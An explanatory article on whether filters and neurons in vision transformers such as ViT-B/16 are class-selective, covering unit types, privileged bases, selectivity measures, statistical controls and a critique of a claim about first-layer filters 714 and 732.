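# Class-selective filters and neurons in vision transformers

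## What are the filters and neurons of a vision transformer, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network for images. It cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. A classifier at the end then gives the picture a label such as "border collie". *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Google Research, presented this design, which adapts the transformer, a network for processing text, with as few changes as possible.

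The network computes many thousands of values as it turns an image into a label. A unit, here, is any one of these values that the network computes for each patch and that a researcher can record. A class is a label in the dataset, and a superclass is a group of related labels, such as "fish". A unit is class-selective if it responds more strongly, on average, to images of one class or a few classes than to images of the rest.

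Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether individual neurons in the brain specialise. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) describe both sides: some neurons in the human temporal lobe fire for one particular person or object, while many neurons in the frontal lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) claimed that filters in vision transformers specialise. They wrote that in the first layer of a ViT, filter 714 activates for elephants and fishes, and filter 732 for dogs and cats. What this claim means depends on what a filter is and what counts as a response.

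### One image through ViT-B/16

Much of the research uses ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16×16 pixels. It takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 14×14, which makes 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. Written out as a row $x^i$ for patch $i$, they go through a linear map:

$$z_0^i = x^i E + p^i$$

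Here $E$ is a learned matrix of 768×768 weights, and $p^i$ is a learned vector that marks the position of the patch and does not depend on the image. Each column of $E$ is a patch-embedding filter. Folded back into a 16×16×3 block, a column has the shape of a tiny colour picture. To get the filter's output at a patch, the model multiplies each pixel value by the filter weight in the same place and adds up the 768 products. The output is strongly positive where the patch matches the filter's pattern and strongly negative where it matches the reversed pattern. With 768 filters, every patch comes out as a vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the patch's token. (That 768 numbers go in and 768 come out is an accident of the Base size. The "Large" model has 1,024 filters for the same patches.)

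The model then puts one more token in front of the 196, the class token (CLS), which starts as the same learned vector for every image. All 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, and each block has two steps:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, which brings each token vector to a standard mean and spread. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. It gives each token a weighted mixture of the contents of all tokens, with weights that the model recomputes for each image. The MLP, a two-layer perceptron, works on each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it. This is a residual connection, and the running sum that a token carries from block to block is the residual stream. After the twelfth block, the classifier normalises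 only the class token and uses it to compute a score for each class.

Leaving out constant terms, the MLP turns a normalised token $u$ into

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(u\,W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(u) = h\,W_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, and $W_{\text{out}}$ brings them back to 768. In between, the model applies the non-linearity GELU to each of the 3,072 numbers separately. $\mathrm{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a hidden neuron. Its column of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines the pattern it responds to, and its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector it adds to the token, scaled by the neuron's value. Across the 12 blocks, these two matrices hold about 57 million of the model's 86 million parameters.

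### Three kinds of unit under one name

Researchers have used the word "neuron" for different parts of a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues mean the output of a patch-embedding filter at one patch. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, mean the hidden neurons, of which ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, mean the 768 output channels of the second layer of each block's MLP. Each output channel is a weighted sum of all 3,072 hidden neurons in its block.

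| Unit | Where it sits | Number in ViT-B/16 | Values for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-embedding filter | before the first block | 768 | 150,528 (196 patches) |
| Hidden neuron | inside each MLP, after GELU | 36,864 | 7,262,208 (197 tokens) |
| Output channel | at the end of each MLP | 9,216 | 1,815,552 (197 tokens) |

A finding about one kind of unit does not carry over to another, because the units receive different information. A patch-embedding filter receives one patch, which is 1/196 of the picture. If an elephant fills the frame, the filter receives only a bit of grey skin, edge or sky at a time. A hidden neuron comes after at least one round of attention, so even in the first block its value can depend on the whole image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, start with filters of only 3×3 or 5×5 pixels, and they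 argue that a 16×16 filter has room to respond to kinds of object. The larger filter does have more room, but it still receives only one patch.

Ghiasi and colleagues also found that a standard visualisation method works only for some kinds of unit. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to raise a chosen unit's value. This produced recognisable textures and objects for hidden neurons, but high-frequency noise for the keys, queries and values, the vectors from which attention computes its mixtures. They attribute the noise to the model packing a great deal of information into only 768 numbers, so that each number mixes many things, whereas the 3,072 hidden neurons have room to keep them separate. Another possible reason concerns whether a unit's axis means anything at all.

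### Why hidden neurons have axes of their own

A token with 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 axes. If we rotate the axes, the numbers change but the point stays where it is. The network's function does not depend on which axes we use for the residual stream. Suppose we multiply a rotation matrix $R$ into everything that produces a token vector, including $E$ and every $W_{\text{out}}$, and multiply its inverse into every matrix that takes token vectors as input. The two cancel, so the new network gives the same answers with different coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves, for an idealised class of networks, that after a generic mixing of this sort, no coordinate of the new network matches any coordinate of the old one.

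The hidden neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the result, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two of them receive the inputs 3 and −3. GELU outputs about 3 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying GELU, the same point has the coordinates 0 and 4.24, which GELU leaves nearly unchanged. Rotating back then gives about 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and use "neuron" only for such axes. They think asking what a single unit stands for makes sense only when its basis is privileged. They add that a privileged basis encourages features of the input to line up with single units, but that the features often don't.

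By this reasoning, we shouldn't expect individual output channels to have meaning, or individual patch-embedding filters either, since no non-linearity acts on each filter's output separately. The architecture gives us no more reason to study filter 714 than a blend of filters 714 and 732, because the output of either is just one of infinitely many directions in the space of token vectors. If filter 714 does represent something, the reason must lie in training.

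Training does seem to make some axes of the residual stream special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a language model with 200 million parameters. Layer normalisation depends slightly on the choice of axes, so they trained a version of the model without that dependence. Rotating its residual stream at random barely changed its performance, so the axes were arbitrary with respect to the model's function. Yet a few coordinates had extreme values far more often than arbitrary axes would allow, and these outliers disappeared when the researchers rotated the stream. They tentatively attributed the outliers to the training algorithm, Adam, which scales the update of every weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Adam to pre-train the original ViTs, so the same could be true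 of them.

Some direct evidence comes from vision transformers. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain scans from the layer outputs of several image networks. They used only the most useful fraction of the coordinates, and repeated the test after randomly rotating the coordinates. In some ViTs, a small set of the original coordinates predicted the scans much better than a small set of rotated ones, although no non-linearity acts on layer outputs. The effect was stronger in models trained on image captions or without labels than in models of the same architecture trained to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet.

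In contrast, *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) found that two families of vision transformer matched each other better once the method could rotate their representations. But rotation gives the fit extra freedom, so the gain shows only that the two families have different axes, not that those axes are meaningless. De Varda and colleagues measured how much the original axes matter in language models. They paired each unit of one model with its best counterpart in another, and the average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The gap was tiny but appeared in all 12 comparisons, and the original axes still fell well short of the best rotation they could find. It is therefore legitimate to study output channels and filters one at a time, but researchers should compare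 a selective one with random directions in the same space before attributing the selectivity to the unit itself.

### One unit, many values

A hidden neuron has 197 responses to an image, one per token. To compare how it responds to images of elephants and buses, one must first reduce these to a single number per image. Ghiasi and colleagues sum over the patches. *IRIS* (2026), a method for measuring how units respond to the orientation of lines, averages over the patches. One could also take the maximum, or the value at the class token.

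The choice between the maximum and the average can reverse a result. For example, a neuron might have the value 2 on the ten patches that show a small elephant and 0 on the rest of that picture, but 0.2 on every patch of a picture of a meadow. Its maximum is higher for the elephant picture (2 against 0.2), while its average is higher for the meadow (0.2 against 0.1).

How much this matters depends on the layer. In the middle of ViT-B/16 the values stay local. Ghiasi and colleagues show a hidden neuron in layer 5 that responds most strongly to an image of a lizard on a gravel road, but it is active on the gravel patches and inactive on the lizard. If its values were averaged over the patches, it would appear to respond strongly to a lizard picture. In the last layer the activity is spread fairly evenly over the image. When the researchers applied the classifier to single patch tokens instead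 of the class token, without retraining, it still labelled 75.75% of images correctly on average, against 84.20% normally. They also kept the class token separate from the patches until the twelfth layer, and the model still reached 78.61%. The class token's value in early and middle layers may therefore carry little information about what the picture contains. It is also unclear whether that value is on the same scale as the patch values. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that normalisation layers implicitly treat the class token differently from the patch tokens, although both go through the same operations.

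### What "specialises to a class" can mean

Even after researchers have chosen a kind of unit and a way to get one number per image, the claim that a hidden neuron specialises in elephants could mean several things. It could mean that the neuron responds more to elephants than to other things, that it responds to little else, or that the model uses it to recognise elephants. One of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

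Whether the neuron responds more to elephants can be tested by comparing its average response to each class. The class selectivity index, for instance, compares the highest class mean with the mean of the other classes. Some class will always have the highest mean, so the size of the difference is what matters.

It is much harder to establish whether the neuron responds to little else. Suppose it passes some threshold on 90% of elephant pictures and on only 1% of all others. That is a very strong preference, but in a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, elephants would still make up only about 8% of the pictures that pass the threshold. A researcher therefore has to examine everything that drives the unit, including moderate responses, across a wide range of images. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent visual feature. It is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated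 ones, which may happen because the network stores more features than it has units (superposition). Neither term refers to classes as such, so the gravel neuron may well be monosemantic even though gravel is not an animal. As de Varda and colleagues argue for language models, a unit that codes for several things can still have a real preference among them.

Recording a neuron's responses can't show whether the model uses it, because that is a question about cause. The usual test is ablation, which means setting the neuron to zero or to a constant and measuring what changes in the model's output. If the neuron matters for elephants, the model should get worse at recognising elephants in particular. It may not get worse at all, because other neurons carry the same information or because the vector that the neuron adds to the token has little effect on the elephant score. *Discovering Influential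 Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the neurons that contribute most to the model's output, layer by layer, and counts how often each one appears for each class. Some appear mainly for particular classes. This is closer to showing use than a high average response is, though the model could still do without some neurons that contribute often.

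## How is a unit's response compared across groups of images?

To find out whether a hidden neuron responds more to elephants than to other things, a researcher shows the network pictures of both and compares the neuron's values. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose the units to study and sort images into groups of equal size.
2. Run every image through the network and record each unit's value at every token.
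3. Reduce these values to one number per image.
4. Average that number over the images in each group.
5. Turn the averages, or the numbers for single images, into a score for how selective the unit is.
6. Repeat the measurement on images that played no part in choosing the unit or its preferred class.

The choices along the way matter a great deal. The same unit can come out as highly selective or as hardly selective at all.

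### Choosing images and recording responses

The groups can be single classes or superclasses. Roughly 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are dog breeds. A neuron that responds equally to every dog and to nothing else is perfectly selective for the superclass "dog", but no single breed stands out from the others. A neuron that responds only to border collies looks weak if the researcher averages its response over all dogs.

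Keeping the groups equal in size avoids two problems. If most of the comparison images show dogs, a stronger response to one class than to the rest mostly means a stronger response than to dogs. The mean of a small group also varies more by chance, so small groups rank highest or lowest more often than they should.

The choice of images within each class also matters. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded the responses of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, only to the 721,536 images it had classified correctly. This leaves out the images that the network misclassified, and a unit that prefers their class may well not respond to them.

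The researcher must also decide whether to record a unit's value before or after the non-linearity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, used the value after it, which is what the next layer receives. With GELU, the choice can reverse the order of two images. Inputs of −1 and −3 become about −0.16 and −0.004, so the image with the lower value before GELU has the higher value after it.

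### From many tokens to one number

The mean, the maximum and the value at the class token each lose something different.

The mean depends most on whatever covers a large part of the picture. The neuron described earlier, with an activation of 2 on the ten patches of a small elephant and 0 elsewhere, had a mean of only 0.1. If its activation were −0.1 on the other 186 patches, which is possible with GELU, the mean would fall to 0.007 and the response to the elephant would barely show in it.

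For patch-embedding filters, the mean loses even more, because these filters are linear. If $e$ is the column of weights that makes up one filter, then

$$\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} x^i e = \left(\frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} x^i\right) e$$

The position vectors add the same constant to a filter's mean output for every image. Apart from that constant, the mean is the filter's response to the average patch of the picture. Edges and textures fall in different places in different patches and mostly cancel out in this average, leaving roughly the picture's overall colour. A high mean for elephants could therefore reflect little more than the colours of elephant photographs. Taking the absolute value of each output before averaging prevents the cancellation, but it also counts a patch that matches the filter's pattern the same as one that matches the reversed pattern.

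The maximum over patches preserves a neuron's response to a small object, but a single stray patch can determine it. A neuron that fired on a random 1% of patches would fire on at least one patch in 86% of images. The maximum also tends to be higher for cluttered images, which contain a wider variety of patches than an image of a bird against an empty sky.

In the last block, it makes sense to use a hidden neuron's value at the class token, because its values at the patches can't affect the label. The MLP there works on each token separately, and the classifier receives only the class token. In early blocks, the class token may have gathered little information about the image. Patch-embedding filters have no value at the class token, because that token doesn't pass through them.

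None of the three is right for every layer. If a neuron prefers elephants under the maximum but not under the mean, the researcher should report both results, because the preference may depend on how large the animals are in the pictures.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a score from neuroscience that many later studies of artificial networks have used. They averaged each unit's response over all positions in the image, then over all test images of each class, and computed

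$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit has the same mean for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class.

Suppose a unit has class means of 2.0 for elephants, 1.6 for fish, 0.2 for dogs and 0.2 for cats. The mean of the last three is 0.67, so the index is (2.0 − 0.67) / (2.0 + 0.67) = 0.5. A unit with means of 2.0 for elephants and 0.67 for each of the other three would also score 0.5. The index alone therefore doesn't show that the first unit responds to fish nearly as strongly as to elephants.

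The index also depends on the unit's baseline. Adding 1 to all four means keeps the differences between the classes the same but lowers the index to 1.33 / 4.67 = 0.29. Two units with equally strong preferences can therefore have quite different scores if one has a higher baseline.

Morcos and colleagues used networks with the non-linearity ReLU, which sets negative numbers to 0, so no class mean could be negative and the index had to lie between 0 and 1. In a vision transformer, GELU can output values down to about −0.17. If a hidden neuron has a mean of 0.3 for elephants and −0.1 for everything else, its index is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. If the two means are 0.1 and −0.1, the formula divides by zero. Leavitt and Morcos add 0.0000001 to the denominator to handle units that never respond, but here that would give an index of 2 million. The problem is worse for output channels and patch-embedding filters,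 whose values have no lower limit.

One way around this is to divide the difference between the means by the unit's standard deviation over all images:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{class}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma}$$

Adding a constant to every response, or multiplying every response by a positive number, leaves $d$ unchanged. The value of $d$ can exceed 1, but it means the same thing for all three kinds of unit.

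When a dataset has many classes, the index also gives high scores to units that respond to many of them. If a unit responds equally to ten of 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest, its mean response to the 999 classes other than the top one is 9/999 of its maximum, so the index is about 0.98. If it responded equally to a hundred of the 1,000 classes, the index would be 0.82. A unit with a high index in an ImageNet model therefore doesn't respond to most classes, but it may respond to dozens of them.

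### Other measures and what they are for

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index misses units with a little information about every class, and they repeated their analyses with mutual information:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a,c} p(a,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the unit's value $a$ reduces our uncertainty about the class $c$. It can rank units in the opposite order to the index. Consider units that fire on every image of certain classes and never on any other, in a dataset of 1,000 equally common classes. A unit for one class has an index of 1 but carries only 0.011 bits. A unit for ten classes carries 0.08 bits. A unit for 500 classes has an index of 0.33 but carries a full bit, the most that a unit with two states can carry. In practice, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales responses during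 training, lowered the class selectivity of units but raised their mutual information.

Both measures summarise a unit's responses to all classes. If a researcher already has a particular class in mind, a more direct measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the share of the class's images that pass a threshold against the share of other images that pass it, as the threshold moves. The area under it equals

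$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(a_{\text{in}} > a_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a_{\text{in}} = a_{\text{out}})$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ is the response to a random image of the class and $a_{\text{out}}$ the response to a random image of any other class. A value of 0.5 means no preference. At 1, every image of the class produces a higher response than every other image. Only the order of the responses counts, so the unit's baseline has no effect.

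Precision and recall require a threshold above which a unit counts as firing. Recall is the share of a class's images on which the unit fires, and precision is the share of the images it fires on that belong to the class. Gale and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly 60 images pass it, following earlier work in which people judged what the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit had in common. On ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, this rule would limit even a perfect unit to a precision of 50/60.

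Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count how many classes appear among a unit's strongest images. They take up to 100 images, each with at least 70% of the unit's highest response, and weight each image by its response. $M$ is the smallest number of classes that together make up a chosen share of the total weight, and $N$ is the number of images. Their score is

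$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

The score is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if $M$ equals $N$. They too call it a "class selectivity index", so a value of 0.9 can mean unrelated things in different papers. With $N = 100$, a unit that needs ten classes still scores 0.91, so it helps that they also list the classes. They found units in the convolutional network VGG-M that were highly selective by this measure, including one for digital clocks in the second layer and one for ladybirds in the fifth. But 100 images are fewer than one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million in their dataset, so the score leaves out all the images that activate the unit moderately.

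Some researchers use a ratio instead. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, compared how active each hidden neuron of a ViT was on one superclass and on a general mix of images, using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures with 100 classes in 20 superclasses. To pick out the neurons for a class, the ratio has to be

$$R = \frac{\text{mean of } |a| \text{ over the class}}{\varepsilon + \text{mean of } |a| \text{ over the mix}}$$

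where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. (The formula in their paper has the two sets of images the other way round, which would give the highest scores to the neurons least active for the class. This is presumably a slip.) $R$ works as a measure of how many times more active the neuron is than usual. However, the absolute value treats a drop below zero as activity. A neuron that is near 0 for most pictures but at −0.15 for every elephant would count as an elephant neuron, although elephants lower its value.

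### Why rare classes make the measures disagree

The measures differ most when each class makes up a small part of the dataset. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 images, 50 for each class. A neuron that outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise might fire on 40 of the 50 border collie images and on 1% of the other 49,950, or about 500. Only 40 of the roughly 540 images that make it fire would then show border collies, a precision of 7%.

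| Measure | What it captures | Score of this neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | how far the highest class mean exceeds the mean of the others | 0.98 |
| AUC | how often a border collie gets a higher response than another image | 0.90 |
| Recall | share of border collies on which it fires | 0.80 |
| Ratio of mean absolute activations | activity on border collies relative to all images | 74 |
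| Correlation with the label | how closely firing and "border collie" go together over all images | 0.24 |
| F1 score (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | whether precision and recall are both high | 0.14 |
| Precision | share of the images it fires on that show border collies | 0.07 |
| Mutual information | how much its value reveals about the class | 0.005 bits |

All of these numbers are correct, but only the first three don't depend on how many other images there are, because they compare averages or proportions within each group. In an experiment with 50 border collies and 50 other pictures, the same neuron would have a precision of about 99%, while its ratio would fall from 74 to about 2. A researcher who tests a neuron on two groups of equal size therefore can't conclude that it fires mostly for one class in a realistic mix of images.

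Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in real units. Of the 2,239 units they analysed in AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among the 60 images that activated them most. The correlation between the two measures across units was 0.38. The hidden unit with the highest index in the network had an index of 0.94, yet no class made up more than 11% of the 100 images that activated it most.

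Gale and colleagues examined one unit in the layer before it. The unit had an index of 0.92, and 59 of its 60 strongest images showed monarch butterflies. Those 59 were only about 5% of the dataset's 1,241 correctly classified monarchs, and another 72 monarchs didn't activate the unit at all, so it is a less reliable butterfly detector than its strongest images suggest. They also looked for the activation threshold with the highest informedness, which is recall minus the share of non-monarchs that pass. Most monarchs passed this threshold, but nearly all the images that passed showed something else, because non-monarchs outnumbered monarchs by almost 600 to 1.

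The index often failed to single out a class. When Gale and colleagues recalculated it using each unit's second-highest class instead of the highest, the average in the last hidden layer fell only from 0.848 to 0.831. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was the orangutan. They also constructed artificial cases in which the index fails. A unit that responds to only one image gets the maximum score of 1, while a unit that responds slightly more to every image of one class than to any other image gets only 0.06.

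Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors. They suggest that, at some threshold, a detector should fire on most images of a class, and most of the images it fires on should belong to that class. This standard is sensible for the word "detector" but strict for a claim of class selectivity. The border collie neuron above falls far short of it, although the neuron is 80 times more likely to fire on a border collie than on another image, and a network could usefully combine it with other neurons. Their figures come from convolutional networks and needn't hold for vision transformers, but the disagreement between the measures follows mostly from arithmetic and can arise in any network with many classes.

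Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested measures more systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, comparing 18 ways to score how well a description such as "border collie" fits a unit. They started with the correct labels for a unit and corrupted them in two ways. One test removed half of the labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The other added as many wrong labels as there were correct ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

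Most of these measures failed when the concept was rare. In a simulation where the concept appeared in one image out of 1,000, removing half of the labels lowered the AUC for predicting the label from the unit by only 0.0003, because the images that lost their labels made up just one in 2,000 of the negatives. So a neuron that fires on all border collies and on equally many pictures of buses would get a nearly perfect AUC for "border collie". The difference between the two means had the same weakness, and so does the class selectivity index, which would fall from 1 to 0.999.

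Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, the overlap between the two sets of images (their intersection divided by their union), and the area under a curve of precision against recall. Correlation was also the best at matching units to their correct descriptions when the researchers already knew what the units represented. Most of these units came from final layers, so the ranking may be different for hidden neurons. (Readers who compare the two papers should note that Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" for what Gale and colleagues call recall, and the reverse.)

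A measure that fails these tests can still be useful. AUC or $d$ is enough to show that a neuron responds more to border collies than to other things. Showing that it responds to little else also requires precision, measured on a dataset with a realistic number of other images.

### Preferences that arise by chance

Even a good measure will produce false preferences if a researcher applies it often enough. ViT-B/16 has 36,864 hidden neurons, so with 1,000 classes there are almost 37 million pairs of neuron and class. Suppose we test each pair and accept a preference if a result that strong would occur by chance only once in 1,000 tests (p = 0.001). Even if no neuron had any preference, we would expect about 36,900 positive results, an average of one per neuron. If the tests were independent, 63% of the neurons would appear to prefer at least one class.

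*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Several combinations of the random model's activations still correlated (p < 0.05) with whether a film review was positive.

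The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the risk of even one false finding at 5% would require a p-value below 0.0000000014 for each of the 37 million pairs. This threshold is so strict that it will miss real but modest preferences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure usually suits a survey of thousands of neurons better. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, for instance to 5%.

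The class selectivity index is above zero even for a neuron that ignores class, because it always compares the class with the highest mean to the rest. With 50 images per class, a neuron that fires on a random 1% of images fires on half an image per class on average, but among 1,000 classes the highest count will usually be four. That class's mean is then 0.08, against 0.01 for the rest, and the index is 0.78. With 700 images per class, the index would still be about 0.4. A neuron that responds to most images would score far lower by chance, so an index value that is well above chance for one neuron may be no higher than chance for another.

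Shuffling the labels gives the right chance level for each neuron. The researcher keeps the neuron's responses but assigns the class labels to the images at random, then recomputes the index, including the choice of the highest class. This preserves how often and how strongly the neuron fires and removes only the link to the classes. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels}\}}{B + 1}$$

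*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this formula for any comparison with a random alternative. The 1 in the numerator keeps the p-value above zero. With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 36,864 neurons at the 5% level would take more than 737,000 shuffles. A method that needs less computation is to record only the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle and compare the real scores with these maxima. Neurons that rarely fire would produce most of the maxima, so the researcher should first express each score relative to that neuron's own chance level.

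Another safeguard is to split the images of each class in half, using the first half to find the preferred class and the second to measure how strong the preference is. The random neuron above would respond most strongly to some class in the first half by chance, but it would have no tendency to respond more strongly to that class in the second. Anything else the researcher chooses by looking at the data, such as the threshold or the most interesting neurons, should also come from the first half. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that researchers should test a unit's description on images other than those that suggested it.

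### Comparing with an untrained network

Shuffled labels and split halves can show that a neuron's preference is real, but not that it came from training. Neurons in a network with random weights can have preferences too. Photographs of sharks contain a lot of blue, for example, so a random neuron that happens to give weight to blue will respond more to sharks, and this difference will survive both checks. To find out whether training produced a preference, a researcher has to run the same analysis on untrained networks of the same architecture.

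This random-weight control can change the conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment on BERT that trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For every layer of the trained model, the classifier did much better than guessing, but for no layer did it do significantly better than classifiers trained in the same way on 100 randomly initialised copies. In a second experiment, on whether a word was a noun, a verb or another part of speech, only the middle layers beat the random models. The other layers may still contain the information. The random models have much of it too, because it is already present in the vectors that represent the words before the first layer, and random layers pass it on. In a vision transformer, random layers could pass on colour and brightness in the same way.

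A proper test needs many untrained networks. Pochinkov and colleagues compared their ViT with only one, and found that the untrained network already had some of the same pattern of which neurons were most active for which classes. One network is enough to suggest that part of the pattern doesn't come from training, but not to measure how unusual the trained model is, because the lowest p-value the formula can give with $B = 1$ is 0.5. The choice of score also matters, because random weights change how often neurons fire, and this alone can raise or lower the class selectivity index. A measure such as AUC makes trained and untrained networks easier to compare.

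Researchers can also randomise the weights of only one block to see whether a preference depends on what that block learned or already exists in its input. Or they can keep all the weights and rotate a layer's activations at random to see whether single neurons are more selective than arbitrary directions in the same space. For patch-embedding filters and output channels, whose axes the architecture doesn't single out, the comparison with random directions is the most important one.

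## Do the first-layer filters prefer some kinds of object?

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that filter 714 activates for elephants and fishes. They judged this by eye, without using any of these measures, from pictures they made by combining a filter with a photograph. Such a picture can show an elephant clearly even if the filter's output is zero everywhere on the elephant, so it is weak evidence. Averages over many photographs would be better evidence, but because the filters are linear, we can work out beforehand that these averages can reveal mostly colour and texture.

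### The claim about filters 714 and 732

Nguyen and colleagues took a pretrained ViT with 768 filters. To picture what filter $j$ captures in patch $i$, they multiplied each pixel value by the filter weight in the same place:

$$V^{i,j} = f_j \otimes x^i$$

Here $f_j$ is the filter as a 16×16×3 block, and $\otimes$ multiplies two blocks number by number. The result is another 16×16×3 block, which can be shown as a tiny picture. They did this for all 196 patches and put the results back in their places to get one picture of the whole photograph for each filter.

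They then compared these pictures for two filters on a few photographs. Filter 714 seemed to bring out fish and elephants of various sizes, but not dogs or cats, while filter 732 seemed to bring out dogs and cats. They concluded that the filters complement one another, each handling its own set of object types. They argued that this happens because training can adjust all 768 weights of a filter to suit many kinds of object at once.

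The evidence consists of chosen examples. The paper reports no mean response for any class, no test on images other than those shown, and no comparison with an untrained filter. It also doesn't define "activate", although a filter's output can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

The paper's measurements concern whole tokens. The researchers clustered similar tokens from 500 photographs in Pascal VOC, a dataset that labels the object at each pixel. The higher the layer, the more often a single object dominated a cluster. This suggests that the model separates objects gradually over its 12 blocks, but it doesn't show that the first-layer filters play any particular role.

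### Why the elephant shows up in the picture

A filter's output at a patch is the sum of the 768 numbers in the product, plus constants. The picture shows these numbers before they are summed, and they can cancel out completely in the sum.

Suppose a photograph shows a flat grey elephant with brightness 0.4 against a flat sky with brightness 0.9, and a filter has weight +1 on the left half of the patch and −1 on the right half. Multiplying the weights by the brightness gives 0.9 and −0.9 in a sky patch, and 0.4 and −0.4 in an elephant patch. A picture of these products therefore has strong stripes in the sky and weak ones on the elephant, which makes the elephant's outline clearly visible. Yet the filter's output is zero in every patch that lies entirely on the elephant or in the sky, because the products in each patch sum to zero.

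Some objects can also stand out more than others in the picture for reasons that have little to do with what they are. If a filter has small weights for red, a ginger cat will look dimmer in its picture than a blue fish. A screen also can't show negative brightness, so how an object looks depends on whether the researcher sets negative products to zero, rescales them or takes their absolute values.

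Other researchers have tested this kind of picture under the name "gradient × input". The gradient is how much the output changes when a pixel changes. For a linear filter, this is the filter's weight at that pixel, so the picture that Nguyen and colleagues used is gradient × input for one filter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made such pictures for Inception v3, a convolutional network, and then replaced its trained weights with random ones, block by block, starting from the top. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still recognisable after they had randomised several blocks.

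They also measured how similar the pictures were before and after randomising the layers. When they ignored the signs of the numbers, the pictures stayed similar, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The pictures no longer showed which pixels raised the score and which lowered it, but they still looked much the same. The input was also easy to make out in pictures from a network that Adebayo and colleagues trained on randomly assigned labels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) likewise reports that a bird's structure stayed visible whichever layer the researchers randomised.

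These experiments used deep convolutional networks, but the explanation applies even more directly to a single filter. The photograph is multiplied by the filter's weights, so its outlines remain unless those weights are close to zero. If we replaced filter 714 with random numbers, we would see the same elephant covered in a repeating grainy pattern.

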